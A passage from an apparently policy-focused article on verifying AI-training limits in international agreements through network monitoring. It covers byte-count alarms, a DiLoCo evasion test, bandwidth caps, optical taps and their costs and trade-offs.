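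One alarm triggered at rates above 1 MB/s and another at more than 2 GB in an hour. All the inference jobs stayed below 1 MB/s once the model had loaded. Loading the model exceeded that rate, so a real system would need to allow for loading.

They then tried to evade detection with DiLoCo, a training method designed for slow connections. Each server trained its own copy of the model for 500 steps before averaging its weight changes with the others, rather than combining gradients at every step. Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each exchange still produced a spike of 150 to 200 MB/s, which set off the alarm.

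The test suggests that a verifier doesn't need precise timestamps, or even individual frames, to detect ordinary training on machines that should be doing light inference. Justifying a tap that records every frame for this purpose would require showing what a byte count misses.

But the counters ran on servers that the prover would control. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own version "trivially spoofable", and their program monitored only the main network card and the connections inside each server. Moving the counters to independent taps would address the risk of false readings without requiring better timing.

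The inference jobs also sent unusually little traffic over the network. The text model ran on a single server, so the link carried little besides requests and answers. By contrast, *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, 2026), a presentation from the optical networking company Lightmatter, shows a rack that divides a model's experts among 18 trays of GPUs. A 1 MB/s limit between trays would make inference there impossible, so the limit has to apply at the boundary of the whole group that serves one copy of the model.

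Even there, 1 MB/s would be too low, because at the output rate Cankaya derives from DeepSeek, 72 GPUs would send customers about 27 MB/s. If prompt processing and answer generation ran on opposite sides of the boundary, the 3.3 GB cache of a single 10,000-token prompt would exceed the hourly allowance.

A more careful prover might also avoid both alarms. At two bytes per parameter, each copy of the 8-billion-parameter model has to send about 16 GB per exchange. Two gigabytes an hour is 48 GB a day, so the prover could make three exchanges a day by spreading each one over eight hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test this, and the model might learn less well with such rare exchanges. The same limit restricts a frontier model much more. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, one exchange would take 28 days.

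### Limiting traffic instead of recording it

A treaty could cap the bandwidth itself. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) mention a networking limit for data centres as one possible rule in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. A hard cap slows training even if nobody spots a violation in time. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that a cap of 1 MB/s would have kept their training jobs from finishing in a reasonable time. They also note that Amodo Design has built a prototype that uses programmable network cards to limit bandwidth for each tray of GPUs.

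Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a version for whole data centres. Each 72-GPU rack gets a connection limited to 1 Gb/s in each direction, averaged over a minute. The company calculates that this is at least twice what the heaviest inference would need. A router assigns incoming requests to racks at random, and racks can't contact one another directly.

The proposal aims to stop the training of models ten times larger than today's frontier models, which it estimates have 6 trillion parameters. A 60-trillion-parameter model would have to be spread over at least 16 racks, with each rack holding some of the layers. To keep the GPUs busy, intermediate results would have to enter each rack at about 11.8 GB/s. The cap allows 0.125 GB/s, so training would take 94 times as long. Random routing raises the slowdown to about 1,500 times, because only one rack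 in 16 holds the layers that need a given result. If the prover compresses the data to a quarter of its size, the slowdown falls to about 370 times. Lucid Computing claims a minimum slowdown of about 350 times.

Lucid Computing has not yet built this system or tested it against attackers, and it says an AI model generated the analysis behind these estimates. Raising the cap to 10 Gb/s would divide the penalty by ten. The penalty would also fall, to about 25, if the prover could choose which racks shared a router, because it could group racks that held the same layers. Lucid Computing therefore recommends that auditors control these assignments and reshuffle them regularly.

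The cap is much weaker against a model of today's size. For 6 trillion parameters, the same formula gives a penalty of about 11. This assumes the same compression and layers 7,168 numbers wide, the top of the range Madhavan gives for current mixture-of-experts models. Exchanging gradients among several copies of the model would add to the penalty. A model small enough to train inside one rack would face no penalty.

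The restrictions would also be disruptive. Racks could only run inference, and any web search or program requested by a model would have to run outside them. This might suit a temporary halt to frontier training, but it would poorly suit an agreement that allowed training up to some limit, because the permitted runs would need fast links too.

### When finer capture is worth the cost

The case for capturing frames is strongest when an agreement permits some training. Approved and forbidden runs both produce large, regular exchanges of gradients, so a byte count may not distinguish them. Captured data can show which computation took place. In Cankaya's system overview, the records could identify each forward pass and the hardware that ran it, so the verifier could check that the data centre runs only approved models.

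Finer capture also helps when legitimate inference traffic is heavy enough to hide training, because headers and timing can help separate the two. For detecting low-communication training, packet contents may matter more than timing, because a prover could spread an exchange over hours and disguise it as ordinary traffic. If a sample caught part of that exchange, the prover would have to explain those bytes as the product of some declared computation.

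Some kinds of training would be hard to recognise from traffic volume even if nobody tried to disguise them. Reinforcement learning is mostly inference and produces relatively little gradient traffic. LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of a model's weights, also sends less data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether bandwidth limits would stop either method.

Random samples should catch a large training run, so the verifier does not need to record every link all the time. The verifier needs full capture mainly to support the stronger claim that nothing undeclared ever crossed any link. Cankaya and colleagues pursue that claim only at the edge of the site.

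Frame capture exposes more of the prover's secrets than a byte count does, and sharing the record requires elaborate safeguards against leaks. A bandwidth limiter doesn't have to read the data, so the prover can encrypt everything that passes through it.

Splitters can also make the live network less reliable. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta showing that some of its optical links already receive much less light than others. He expects splitters that divert 10% of the light to cause a measurable rise in failures across a large fleet, and even a brief interruption can disturb a training job. Sampling carries the same risk because it also needs splitters on every link.

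Optical taps would miss traffic that stays on copper inside a rack, whether they were used for sampling or full capture. NVIDIA's current racks connect 72 GPUs this way, and Cankaya expects that a future version with 576 could train what now counts as a frontier model on its own. Lucid Computing's figures suggest that this would be slow. At the speed it assumes, a 72-GPU rack would need almost 11 years to train a 6-trillion-parameter model on 40 trillion tokens. The larger rack would have to be about 20 times as fast as the 72-GPU rack to finish in six months. A prover that wanted to train faster would have to combine racks, and the traffic between them would normally cross optical links.

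Cankaya would start with taps at the edge, then tap the storage links over several months to a year. The links between GPUs would follow over several years, as manufacturers produced enough optical switches and transceivers.
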